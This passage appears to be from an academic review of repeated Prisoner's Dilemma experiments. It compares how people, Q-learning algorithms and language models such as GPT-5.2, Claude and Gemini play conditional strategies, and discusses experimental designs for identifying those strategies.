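Suppose people depart from their strategy in one move out of ten, about the error rate that Anwar and Georgalos estimate for participants who could chat. A partner plays C C D C C, and the person plays C C C D C.

| Strategy | Prescribed moves | Mismatches | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | C C C D C | 0 | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 |
| ALLC | C C C C C | 1 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066 |
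| GRIM | C C C D D | 1 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066 |

These moves are nine times as likely from a tit-for-tat (TFT) player as from a player following either always cooperate (ALLC) or Grim Trigger (GRIM). The evidence comes only from round 4, where retaliating counts against ALLC, and round 5, where cooperating again counts against GRIM.

If the partner never defects and the person cooperates throughout, all three strategies prescribe C C C C C, and each has a likelihood of 0.590. After 30 rounds of joint cooperation, the three likelihoods are still equal, at 0.042, so watching for longer doesn't help to tell the strategies apart.

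The same thing happens when researchers estimate shares for a whole group. If φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the shares of the three strategies, the likelihood of a fully cooperative record is

0.590φ₁ + 0.590φ₂ + 0.590φ₃ = 0.590,

whatever the shares are, because they add up to one. A group made up entirely of GRIM players fits such records exactly as well as a group of unconditional cooperators. Sorting people by their behaviour instead of using a fixed list, as Montero-Porras and colleagues did, can't help here either, since identical records end up in the same group.

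In practice some participants meet a defection, and their records determine the estimated share of each cooperative strategy among everyone else. This is reasonable if they resemble the participants who didn't meet one. But when the partner rarely defects first, most of them defected first themselves, and they may be rather different from the participants who kept cooperating.

In the experiment behind *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants looked at records of play and built models of the strategy that had produced them. When several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes. A record of cooperation does not support that inference, though it is an easy one to make.

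### How little GPT-5.2's partners revealed

Anwar and Georgalos count how many rounds came after a defection in the same supergame, which are the only informative ones.

| Treatment | Informative rounds, all supergames (%) | Informative rounds, last three (%) | Supergames in which cooperation broke down (%) | Breakdowns in which the participant defected first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 46.5 | 33.3 | 64.3 | 99.6 |
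| AI, pre-play chat | 15.8 | 13.1 | 26.8 | 81.5 |
| AI, chat every round | 16.1 | 14.8 | 31.7 | 95.0 |
| Human, chat every round | 28.5 | 19.3 | – | – |

Each participant played 30 rounds, of which only about five were informative in the two treatments with AI chat. With so few rounds to distinguish among five strategies that open with cooperation, the results are imprecise. The share of ALLC was 25.5 percentage points higher with GPT-5.2 than with a human partner, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 52.

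The clearest evidence would come from supergames in which GPT-5.2 defected without provocation. Based on the published percentages, it defected first in about 22 of 1,260 supergames, most of them in the pre-play treatment. Otherwise, the estimates of participants' conditional strategies rest almost entirely on how people behaved after their own defections.

That is awkward. Someone who defects first and goes on defecting can look like a GRIM player, as an earlier example showed, and someone who stops can look like a saint. Say a participant defects once in round 3, takes the retaliation in round 4 and carries on cooperating:

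| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's moves | C | C | D | C | C |
| Partner's moves (TFT) | C | C | C | D | C |
| What ALLC prescribes | C | C | C | C | C |
| What TFT prescribes | C | C | C | C | D |
| What GRIM prescribes | C | C | C | D | D |

Always cooperate (ALLC) fails to predict one of the participant's moves, tit-for-tat (TFT) two and grim trigger (GRIM) three. At an error rate of 0.1, an unconditional cooperator is nine times as likely as a TFT player to produce this record, even though the participant tried to exploit the AI and stopped when it retaliated. Because people could chat before every round, and so could apologise and start again, some of the estimated 40% who "always cooperate" may have done the same.

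Counting what people did after GPT-5.2 defected is a more direct way to look at the same data. Depending on the treatment, they punished it in 32% to 72% of cases, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. With chat before every round, they let 68% of its defections pass. Hardly any of this behavior looks like strict GRIM. But most of those defections were GPT-5.2's retaliation for something the participant had done, so participants who let one pass might have been forgiving the AI or just accepting a penalty.

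### When people know the machine's rule

Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows what participants expected GPT-5.2 to do. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, avoided this problem by having participants play a computer program that followed GRIM and explaining the rule to them in full. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rule before starting, and in each round the screen showed the move the program was about to make.

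With the partner's strategy fixed and known, the game becomes an individual decision with a correct answer. Joint cooperation earned 75 points each and joint defection 30 each. A lone defector earned 120 and a lone cooperator 15. The threshold for cooperating with a GRIM partner is therefore

δ = (T − R)/(T − P) = (120 − 75)/(120 − 30) = 0.5.

Above that continuation probability, a player who wants the most points should cooperate in every round, and below it they should defect in every round. Switching partway never earns more points. At δ = 0.7, cooperation earns an expected 250 points and defection 190. At δ = 0.4, cooperation earns 125 and defection 140.

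Each participant played 24 supergames, four at each of six continuation probabilities shown on the screen. The first two samples played online, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7. After referees questioned how robust the results were, the researchers ran a third sample in the laboratory, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.85. The higher probabilities made the games longer and closer to those in other experiments.

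| | Students, online | Amazon Mechanical Turk workers | Students, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 149 | 101 |
| Made the best choice in every round (%) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperated in first rounds, lowest δ (%) | 10 | 26 | 15 |
| Cooperated in first rounds, highest δ (%) | 76 | 74 | 78 |
| Cooperated at least once after their own defection (%) | 52 | 54 | 60 |
| Did so in at least three supergames (%) | 24 | 30 | 34 |
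| Switched at least once from cooperating to steady defection (%) | 78 | 69 | 75 |

(The paper's introduction gives 40% for laboratory students who cooperated after defecting. That is the share who never did.)

Almost nobody followed the theory exactly. Fewer than 8% of participants in any sample met even the looser standard of making the best choice about 94% of the time. In the laboratory sample, 86% would have earned more by ignoring the continuation probability and cooperating in all 24 supergames.

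Still, they were not choosing at random. First-round cooperation rose steeply with the continuation probability, and mistakes were most common near the threshold, where they cost least. At δ = 0.4, over half of the online participants opened with cooperation when they should have defected. Duffy and colleagues compared the students with a statistical model of earlier games between people. For beginners, that model predicts a rise in first-round cooperation from 46% to 56% as δ goes from 0.1 to 0.7. The online students went from 10% to 76%. Knowing the program's rule seems to have made people more responsive to incentives, which is some support for the idea that people reason strategically about machines. (The researchers ran no human pairs of their own, and the Mechanical Turk workers responded less strongly than the students.)

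The most puzzling behaviour is cooperating after defecting. Once a participant has defected, the program defects for the rest of the supergame, so cooperating earns 15 points instead of 30 and doesn't change what the program does. Kindness is an unlikely motive, since the program has no use for points. Some participants may have been checking that the program really never forgave, but that wouldn't explain doing it in three or more supergames. The behaviour became less common with experience but never disappeared. If people try to make up with a partner they know is unforgiving, then a return to cooperation with GPT-5.2 isn't good evidence of a forgiving strategy.

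### Guessing when the game will end

Duffy and colleagues did not expect the other common mistake, which they call end-timing. Many participants cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently guessing that the round was the last. A correct guess would earn a high payoff because the program could not respond. But the chance of the game ending is the same after every round, so participants had no basis for guessing.

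One student in the laboratory sample, playing with δ at 0.85, cooperated for five rounds and defected in the sixth. The supergame happened to end there, and the student gained 45 points by defecting. Two supergames later, the same student again defected in round 6, but play continued to round 15. The student earned 765 points in that supergame, compared with the 1,125 that cooperating throughout would have earned.

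Confusion alone doesn't explain end-timing. Among the online students, those who scored above the median on a reasoning test were 28 percentage points less likely to cooperate in round 4 than in round 1, other things equal, compared with 10 points for the rest. End-timing also became more common with practice in both online samples, rising from 10% to 14% of supergames among the students and from 8% to 12% among the Mechanical Turk workers.

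Someone who defects first and keeps defecting is easily mistaken for a GRIM player. In the GPT-5.2 results, some of the 56% estimated to have played GRIM after pre-play chat quite possibly defected because they guessed the game was about to end.

Duffy and colleagues explain their results with a model of inattention. A participant arrives with a default idea, d, of how much better cooperating is than defecting, taken from life outside the laboratory. Thinking about the game gives them a noisy signal, s, of the true difference. Their estimate is a weighted average of the two,

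λs + (1 − λ)d, with λ = σ²/(σ² + σᵢ²),

where σ² is the variance of the person's initial estimate and σᵢ² is the noise in the signal. People who find the game hard have noisy signals and so lean more on their default. In line with this, people who called themselves patient cooperated more, but only among those with lower scores on the reasoning test (and the link was weak among the Mechanical Turk workers). If the model is right, many people will bring their everyday habits to an AI agent even when they know exactly how it works.

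Participants cooperated more often on their first move with the disclosed program than with a GPT-5.2 that could not chat. The rate was 78% with the program in Duffy's laboratory sample, at a continuation probability of 0.85, and 58% with GPT-5.2, at 0.8, even though the threshold for cooperation was higher in Duffy's sample (0.5 rather than 0.35). When GPT-5.2 could announce a rule before play, the rate was 92%. The students and payoffs differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people hold back from a machine mainly when they don't know how it will respond.

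The experiment can't show which conditional strategy its participants would use. The program cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects, so GRIM and TFT players would both cooperate with it in every round. Duffy and colleagues considered using a TFT program but decided against it because returning to cooperation can be sensible against TFT, and they wanted a partner against which doing so was clearly a mistake.

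### Earlier programmed opponents

Psychologists and economists have used programmed partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma since at least the 1960s, but participants usually knew much less about them. Duffy and colleagues recount that in 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan told people they faced a programmed opponent but didn't say what its strategy was. The opponent was really an experimenter playing tit-for-tat (TFT).

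Murnighan and Roth (1983), in *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, used twelve sets of payoffs, three continuation probabilities and two opponent strategies, TFT and GRIM. Cooperation depended on the payoffs and the continuation probability together, and a model based on whether cooperation could be an equilibrium predicted it best, so participants seemed to follow the logic of repeated games. They believed they were playing a different person in each of three sessions, but their opponent was always the experimenter. The study therefore provides some evidence about how people respond to strict conditional rules, but none about how they respond to machines.

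In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, theory predicts constant defection. Kreps and colleagues argued in 1982 that this changes if each player thinks the other might be someone who reciprocates. A selfish player then has a reason to cooperate early, because defecting would reveal their selfishness and end the cooperation, and a reason to defect near the end. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, created this uncertainty by telling participants that they had a certain chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. Cooperation was higher when that chance was 50% than in sessions with no computers.

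The possibility that a machine is playing a conditional strategy can be enough to make people cooperate. People who cooperate to protect a reputation are hard to recognise, because they make the same early moves as sincere reciprocators. Some people may also cooperate without a strategic reason. Andreoni and Miller found steady cooperation even after 200 single-shot rounds in a group that couldn't build reputations.

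*The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) reviewed 90 experiments with computer players. People generally acted more selfishly and more rationally with computers than with other people, and often learned to exploit the computers. In early studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated much more with programs that used conditional strategies such as tit-for-tat than with programs that cooperated at a fixed rate. We would expect this if people notice whether their own moves affect what the program does, but the overall cooperation rate doesn't show which rule people follow when they respond.

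### Designs that would identify strategies

The obvious remedy is an agent that sometimes defects on purpose. One defection is not enough, because tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) players let it pass just as unconditional cooperators do, and win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) players react to it just as GRIM players do. A plan with one single defection and one double defection separates all of these:

| Strategy | Moves over nine rounds |
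|---|---|
| Agent's plan | C C D C C D D C C |
| ALLC | C C C C C C C C C |
| TF2T | C C C C C C C D C |
| GRIM that tolerates one defection | C C C C C C C D D |
| TFT | C C C D C C D D C |
| GRIM | C C C D D D D D D |
| WSLS | C C C D D D C D D |

Few games in the GPT-5.2 experiment would have been long enough for this plan. At a continuation probability of 0.8, only about one supergame in six reaches round 9, compared with two in three at 0.95. Experimenters could instead spread the defections over several supergames, preferably in early rounds, before players' attempts to time the end of the game make their responses harder to interpret.

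Participants may also notice that an agent with a fixed plan ignores what they do, which leaves them no reason to cooperate. An agent that reciprocates imperfectly avoids this problem. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports an early experiment with such an agent, in which 41 West German adolescents each played three games of 100 rounds against a computer that copied their last move only with a certain probability. The researchers used two probabilities, chosen so that each had a different best response, and cooperation differed between them as rational play would predict.

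Suppose an agent copies the person's last move with probability r and otherwise does the opposite. In a long game with the GPT-5.2 payoffs, someone who always cooperates averages 30r points a round, and someone who always defects averages 37 − 20r. Cooperation is better if r is above 0.74. An agent with r = 0.9 would therefore reward cooperation even though it defects on a steady cooperator in one round out of ten.

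Asking people for their strategy before play covers situations that never arise. A participant could say what they would do if GPT-5.2 defected first, even if it never did. It also allows for people who haven't settled on a single rule. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023), participants could specify strategies with an element of chance. A majority did so, though their strategies became less random over time and moved towards TFT, GRIM and ALLD. Records of moves can easily be misleading when strategies involve chance. If everyone in a group has a 50% chance of retaliating against a defection, and each person meets only one, about half the group will look like TFT players and the rest like unconditional cooperators.

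Written strategies are hard to use when players can talk, though, because people can't specify in advance how they will respond to an apology that GPT-5.2 hasn't made yet. It may be easier to let people play freely and ask them what they expect. Two questions would help a lot: how likely is the agent to cooperate next round if you cooperate now, and how likely if you defect?

The gap between the answers measures how conditional the person thinks the agent is. Suppose someone is sure that GPT-5.2 will cooperate after they cooperate, and thinks it will cooperate with probability b after they defect. The calculation is the same as for someone deciding whether to exploit the agent, so cooperating earns more points than defecting only if b is below about 0.56, a gap of more than about 44 percentage points. People who see a smaller gap and still cooperate are probably not doing it to earn more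 points.

The same questions would show why people opened with defection against a silent GPT-5.2. A defector who answers 95% and 90% is exploiting an agent they think is harmless, while one who answers 10% and 10% is protecting themselves. Experimenters would have to ask before play begins and pay for accurate answers, because people's beliefs about machines can be self-serving, as von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis found.

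## Which conditional strategies do trained agents play?

Researchers can check people's expectations about how an AI agent would react to a defection by having a program defect against the agent as often as they like. Some simple learning algorithms store their strategy in a table, so researchers can read it directly instead.

### How Q-learning produces a strategy

Q-learning lets a program learn from payoffs alone, without a description of the game. Economists are interested in it because pricing algorithms that use it can learn to keep prices high together without anyone programming them to. Kasberger and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning algorithms play the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as their human participants.

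In the main version, an algorithm bases its move only on the last round, which leaves four possible states, CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own move first. For each state s and move a (cooperate or defect), it keeps a current estimate, Q(s, a), of what that move will earn in the long run, with later payoffs discounted by δ. It usually makes the move with the higher estimate. Sometimes it picks a move at random, which lets it improve its estimates for moves it would otherwise not try. These random moves become rarer as training goes on.

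After each round the algorithm updates one number, the one for the state it was in and the move it made:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × highest Q in the next state).

Here π is the payoff it has just earned, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much weight new experience gets. In the main version α is 0.15.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and joint cooperation earns 40, so cooperating together forever is worth 40/0.1 = 400 and defecting together forever is worth 25/0.1 = 250. An algorithm in state CC has an estimate of 400 for cooperating. It cooperates, but the partner defects, so it earns 12 and moves to state CD, where its better option is worth 250. The new estimate is

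0.85 × 400 + 0.15 × (12 + 0.9 × 250) = 375.55.

If this happens often enough, defecting in state CC ends up with the higher number, and the algorithm's strategy changes.

Each pair of algorithms trained until neither one's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, up to a limit of one billion rounds. They then stopped learning and played 1,000 more rounds. The researchers did this with 1,000 pairs for each game.

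A finished strategy consists of the better move in each of the four states. An algorithm that cooperates only in CC has learned the responses of Grim Trigger (GRIM), and one that cooperates only in CC and DC has learned those of tit-for-tat (TFT).

Kasberger and colleagues could read the algorithms' strategies directly, so they could also test strategy frequency estimation, which researchers use to estimate people's strategies. They made one algorithm in each pair deviate from its strategy in three random rounds and estimated the other algorithm's strategy from its moves. The estimates came close to the true shares. The method can evidently work well when one player sometimes defects, but GPT-5.2 seldom defected against its human partners.

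### Algorithms and people in the same games

The researchers combined three rewards for joint cooperation (R) with four values of δ to make twelve games. They compared the algorithms with people from their own and earlier experiments. Each cell shows the percentage of moves that were cooperative, first for people and then for algorithms.

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8, 0 | 21, 0 | 45, 3 |
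| 0.75 | 19, 0 | 60, 0.4 | 68, 31 |
| 0.90 | 36, 9 | 80, 39 | 89, 66 |
| 0.95 | 52, 38 | 83, 55 | 88, 60 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Both groups generally cooperated more as δ and R rose, but the algorithms needed much stronger incentives. With δ at 0.75 and R at 40, people cooperated in 60% of their moves and the algorithms almost never did, although cooperation can be an equilibrium under those conditions. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people learn to cooperate throughout their lives and can interpret each other's intentions, while the algorithms start from scratch.

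The algorithms' cooperation rates also depend on how often they try random moves. When they did so about fifty times as often, they cooperated slightly more than people did in the two games with δ = 0.95 and R = 40 or 48. But with the same δ and R = 32, their cooperation rate fell from 38% to 8%.

### Why the training partner matters

The next table shows what the algorithms had learned in the four games where they could expect the most from cooperation (in percent).

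| δ | R | ALLC | TFT | WSLS | Cooperate only after joint defection | GRIM | ALLD | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 7 | 0 | 43 | 18 |
| 0.90 | 48 | 11 | 8 | 15 | 56 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 13 | 19 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 23 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 64 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

People in these games mostly used strategies related to TFT and GRIM. The algorithms often learned win-stay lose-shift (WSLS), which is nearly absent from the estimates for people, or a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift. Under that rule, an algorithm cooperates only if both players defected in the last round.

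Two such algorithms alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. They average 36.5 points each per round, compared with the 48 points (R) they would earn from steady cooperation. The rule is also easy to exploit. Against a partner who always defects, the algorithm averages 18.5 points and the partner averages 37.5.

The researchers explain how algorithms can end up with this odd rule. If both algorithms defect in every state early in training, each keeps earning 25, and its estimate for defecting after joint defection may drift below its estimate for cooperating there. If both happen to switch to cooperating at about the same time, both earn R, which raises the estimate for cooperating. They still defect after joint cooperation, so the cycle starts again. Defecting when the partner cooperates would earn 50, only 2 points more than cooperating when R is 48, which probably helps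 explain why the rule is so common at R = 48 and much rarer at R = 40.

The figures for GRIM are zero even though some algorithms learned its responses. Those algorithms finished training in joint defection and never cooperate from there, so the researchers count them as always defecting. During training, a single random defection ends cooperation between two GRIM algorithms, and it resumes only if both later cooperate at random in the same round.

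All these algorithms trained with one partner in a single unbroken game. Kasberger and colleagues then tried two other arrangements. In the first, the same two algorithms played many supergames, each with a fresh start. Cooperation still came mainly from WSLS and win-shift lose-shift. In the second, ten algorithms trained as a group and got a new partner for each supergame, as people do in the laboratory. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from GRIM and its relatives. Cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40.

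The change of partners seems to matter more than the fresh starts, although the researchers say that longer training in the groups could also have contributed. A plausible reason partners matter is that two algorithms that always train together can settle into a routine that works only for them. Alternating between joint cooperation and joint defection, for example, requires both algorithms to switch at the same time. An algorithm with nine possible partners needs a strategy that does reasonably well with any of them, and GRIM loses only one round to a steady defector.

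None of these algorithms trained with people. Someone playing with one that had trained with a single partner might find that it ignored their cooperation and responded well only to joint defection, which they would not expect from playing with other people.

### How language models respond to a defection

A language model has no such table, so researchers have to infer its strategy from its moves, as they do with people. They can, however, control its partners completely.

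Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested several since-replaced models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The prompt stated that each game had ten rounds. When its partner was a program that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 cooperated in that round and defected in the other nine, as a GRIM player would. It never defected against a program that always cooperated.

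GPT-4 earned 90 points against this partner by defecting nine times, while a TFT player would have earned 74. But GPT-4 would have done badly with a partner who punished it for not returning to cooperation.

The researchers also had 195 people play ten rounds with GPT-4, without telling them whether their partner was a person or a machine. For some participants, the prompt made GPT-4 predict their next move before choosing its own. Predicting first slightly increased joint cooperation but had no clear effect on people's scores. It also made participants more likely to think they were playing with a human.

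Newer models vary much more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, ten of which were about cooperation. Most games had ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models cooperated after their partner cooperated or defected.

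| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 |

Most of these models cooperate conditionally. GPT-5 Nano nearly always defects, although GPT-5.2, from the same family, played much like tit-for-tat when paired with people. Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated, so a partner could earn more by defecting.

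Affonso describes the Claude models as close to TFT and the Gemini 3 models as close to GRIM, because Gemini 3 rarely cooperated after a defection. But the rate of cooperation after a defection can't distinguish the two strategies, which differ only once the partner goes back to cooperating. A GRIM player then keeps defecting, which lowers the percentage in the first column.

That percentage is lower for Gemini 3 than for Claude, so the description may be correct. But the gap may also be partly due to the tenth round, in which Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated. A model that otherwise always matched a cooperative partner would then do so in only eight responses out of nine, or 89%. This leaves a good part of the gap unexplained, but the figures also pool ten different games, and the most advanced models played each opponent only once per game.

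A model's apparent willingness to forgive also depends on its opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against classic strategies and each other. In a tournament full of classic strategies, GPT-4o mini cooperated 16% of the time after a partner had exploited it. The rate was 47% when most of its opponents were other language models or a program that inferred its partner's strategy. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in that tournament, at 63%. A forgiveness rate from one tournament is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a person who defected once and then apologised.

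### Text, preference training and prompts

An agent built on a language model could play a conditional strategy because of the text it learned from, its preference training, or the prompt its user writes. The text includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In preference training, which usually comes next, the developer trains the model on judgements about which responses are better. The source of the strategy matters because a user can rewrite a prompt in a minute but can't easily change the effects of training.

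Prompts are the easiest to study because researchers can change them without changing the model's weights. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection if the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. If the prompt said that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had copies of one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, play each other using different decision procedures. In one, the model predicted its partner's next move and chose the best reply. This can't support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to either move. In another, the model guessed its partner's whole strategy from past moves and compared plans for the rounds ahead. As Kang's theory predicted,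 the second procedure could sustain cooperation that depends on future rounds, while the first generally failed.

The failed procedure is modelled on the prediction prompt that slightly increased joint cooperation between GPT-4 and people, so a prompt that helps one model cooperate won't necessarily help another.

The goal stated in the prompt can also affect how agents play. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, kept the weights of three open models fixed and changed only the goal in the prompt and who played whom. Two of the models cooperated most when they played everyone repeatedly and also belonged to competing teams. These experiments show that prompts can greatly change a model's strategy, but they don't explain why different models play differently with the same prompt.

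The influence of texts about game theory is harder to isolate. Testing it directly would require training a model without them, so researchers disguise the game instead. Akata and colleagues called the options J and F, and Tonini and Galke called them "action a" and "action b". In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the prompt never reveals the game's name or the opponent's strategy, so the model has to infer the strategy from the moves.

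GPT-4 remained unforgiving under nearly all the labels and units that Akata and colleagues tried, so the familiar words don't seem to trigger this behaviour. But a model can still recognise the relabelled game from its payoffs, especially the classic 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Affonso found that models played similarly in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. We would expect more similar rates if the models were simply reciting the same textbooks. He argues that the textbooks give models a similar grasp of strategy, while each company's later training determines how cooperative they are.

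This fits the Claude models, whose four most advanced versions cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. It fits OpenAI's models less well, as their rates ranged from 1.5% to 54%. Companies also use different texts, model sizes and training methods, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. Affonso had the cheaper models play each other as well as fixed strategies, while the most advanced ones faced only fixed strategies, so some of the differences in cooperation may come from their opponents.

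A better test would compare the same model before and after preference training. Affonso cites a study by Cheung and colleagues that made this comparison for moral dilemmas and found that preference training strengthened a bias towards inaction. Doing the same in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would show whether preference training makes a model more forgiving, less conditional, or both.

Training models to reason at length before they answer may also affect how they play. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which this training made models less cooperative. In its own experiments, however, all six models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they were reasoning models.

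A person can't assume that an agent will keep its strategy when the company behind it switches to a newer model. In Affonso's tests, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6%. Cooperation rose between Google's models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A customer who has spent months learning how an agent responds might not realize that they need to start again.

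### Do agents respond to the continuation probability?

People cooperate more when they expect a longer game. An agent that doesn't adjust to the game's expected length could be easy to exploit near the end of a game, or needlessly uncooperative at the start of a long one.

Q-learning algorithms respond to δ only through training. The formula that updates their estimates includes δ, so algorithms trained with a higher δ usually learn to cooperate more. Once learning stops, the strategy depends only on the last few moves, so a trained algorithm would play the same way even if the game suddenly became much shorter. A language model, by contrast, can respond to a new value of δ as soon as it appears in the prompt.

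Early language models adjusted little to the probability that the game would continue (δ). In a previous version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 play each other and found that cooperation hardly changed with δ or with the payoff for mutual cooperation (R). Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 didn't adjust to δ either.

Payne and Alloui-Cros tested this with two later models, whose prompts stated the chance that the game would end after each round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, GRIM can support cooperation only if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The models' cooperation rates were as follows (in percent):

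| δ | Average rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 10 | 85 | 88 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 77 | 87 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2 | 96 |

Gemini nearly stopped cooperating when games became too short to sustain cooperation, as a selfish player should in theory. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating, but its strategy probably hadn't become more cooperative. When games last 1.3 rounds on average, most moves are opening moves, and a model that opens with cooperation has few chances to retaliate.

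The models also had to explain each move. At δ = 0.25, Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in 146 of the 148 explanations that the researchers' coding programs agreed on, while GPT-4o mini did so in 3 of 10. GPT-4o mini once noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then cooperated anyway to "foster trust". These explanations match the models' behaviour, but they don't prove what caused it. The researchers also ran each tournament only once.

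Some evidence suggests that reasoning models respond more strongly to the discount factor than other models do. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports experiments with a donation game, in which a player can give something up so that another player benefits. The agents learned about each other's past conduct through gossip, and the researchers set the discount factor at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. Cooperation rose with the discount factor for most models, especially reasoning models. The result may not carry over to two players who keep meeting each other.

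A known last round is another test, because players then have no future cooperation left to protect. GPT-4 played the last round like any other. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time through round 9 and never in round 10, so it seems to respond to the end of the game. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, well above the 10% to 20% that Affonso gives for people. He suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out that they don't apply reasoning about the end of the game to cooperation.

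These tests work only if the model knows how long the game may last. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated sustained cooperation as a departure from what theory predicts for a game of known length. The researchers later found that their prompts had never mentioned the length. Cooperating 89% to 95% of the time, as the models did, could be a good strategy in a game of unknown length.

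Anwar and Georgalos kept δ at 0.8 in all their treatments, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 would behave differently if a supergame were likely to end sooner. If it wouldn't, a participant who knew that a supergame was about to end could safely defect against it, even though it reliably punishes defection in longer games.

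## Can a person's rewards and punishments influence a trained agent?

Grim Trigger (GRIM) deters people because they can foresee what they will lose by defecting. An AI agent may have nothing comparable to lose, because its weights normally stay fixed during use, it usually has no money of its own, and it may keep no record of the last encounter.

Threatening such an agent can still work if the threat or the punishment changes something that determines the agent's moves, such as the text in its context during the interaction, the notes it keeps between interactions, or its weights when the developer retrains it.

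### Reaction within one interaction

Suppose an agent mistakenly defects in round 1 against a person who cooperated, then follows its usual strategy. The person can keep cooperating, or punish the agent by defecting in round 2 and then cooperate again. The table shows the agent's moves and the person's points in rounds 2 to 5, with the GPT-5.2 payoffs.

| Agent's strategy | Agent's moves if the person overlooks it | Person's points | Agent's moves if the person punishes once | Person's points |
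|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C C C C | 120 | C C C C | 127 |
| TFT | C C C C | 120 | C D C C | 97 |
| WSLS | D D D D | 0 | D C C C | 107 |
| GRIM or ALLD | D D D D | 0 | D D D D | 17 |

Punishment improves the agent's conduct only if it plays win-stay lose-shift (WSLS), as many of the Q-learning algorithms did. A tit-for-tat (TFT) agent would have gone back to cooperating without being punished, and if the person does punish it, it retaliates and the person loses 23 points. Against GRIM or always defect (ALLD), the person can only limit the damage by continuing to defect. So the right response to a defection depends on the agent's strategy, which the person usually doesn't know.

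Unlike a punishment, a threat can influence an agent before it defects, but only if the agent's moves depend on what its partner is likely to do next. Some language models seem to meet this condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, nearly stopped cooperating when games became too short for retaliation to matter. A language model also processes the person's messages, so a threat in the chat could change its moves before anyone defects. The participants who played GPT-5.2 seldom threatened it, and it seldom defected first, so that experiment provides little evidence about whether threats would restrain a less cooperative model.

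### Memory across interactions

GPT-5.2 started every supergame without a record of the previous ones. If a participant felt cheated in one supergame and defected at the start of the next to get even, nothing in the model's context would have explained the defection. A TFT agent would have retaliated, so the punishment would only have started a new conflict.

Forgetting also weakens the agent's own threats. Say a customer makes one move per visit, there is an 80% chance of another visit each time, and the agent plays GRIM but keeps its record of the customer until the next visit only with probability m. Without a record, it starts again with cooperation. A customer who always defects earns 37 points on the first visit and an average of 17m + 37(1 − m) on each later one. Over five visits that comes to

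37 + 4 × (37 − 20m) = 185 − 80m.

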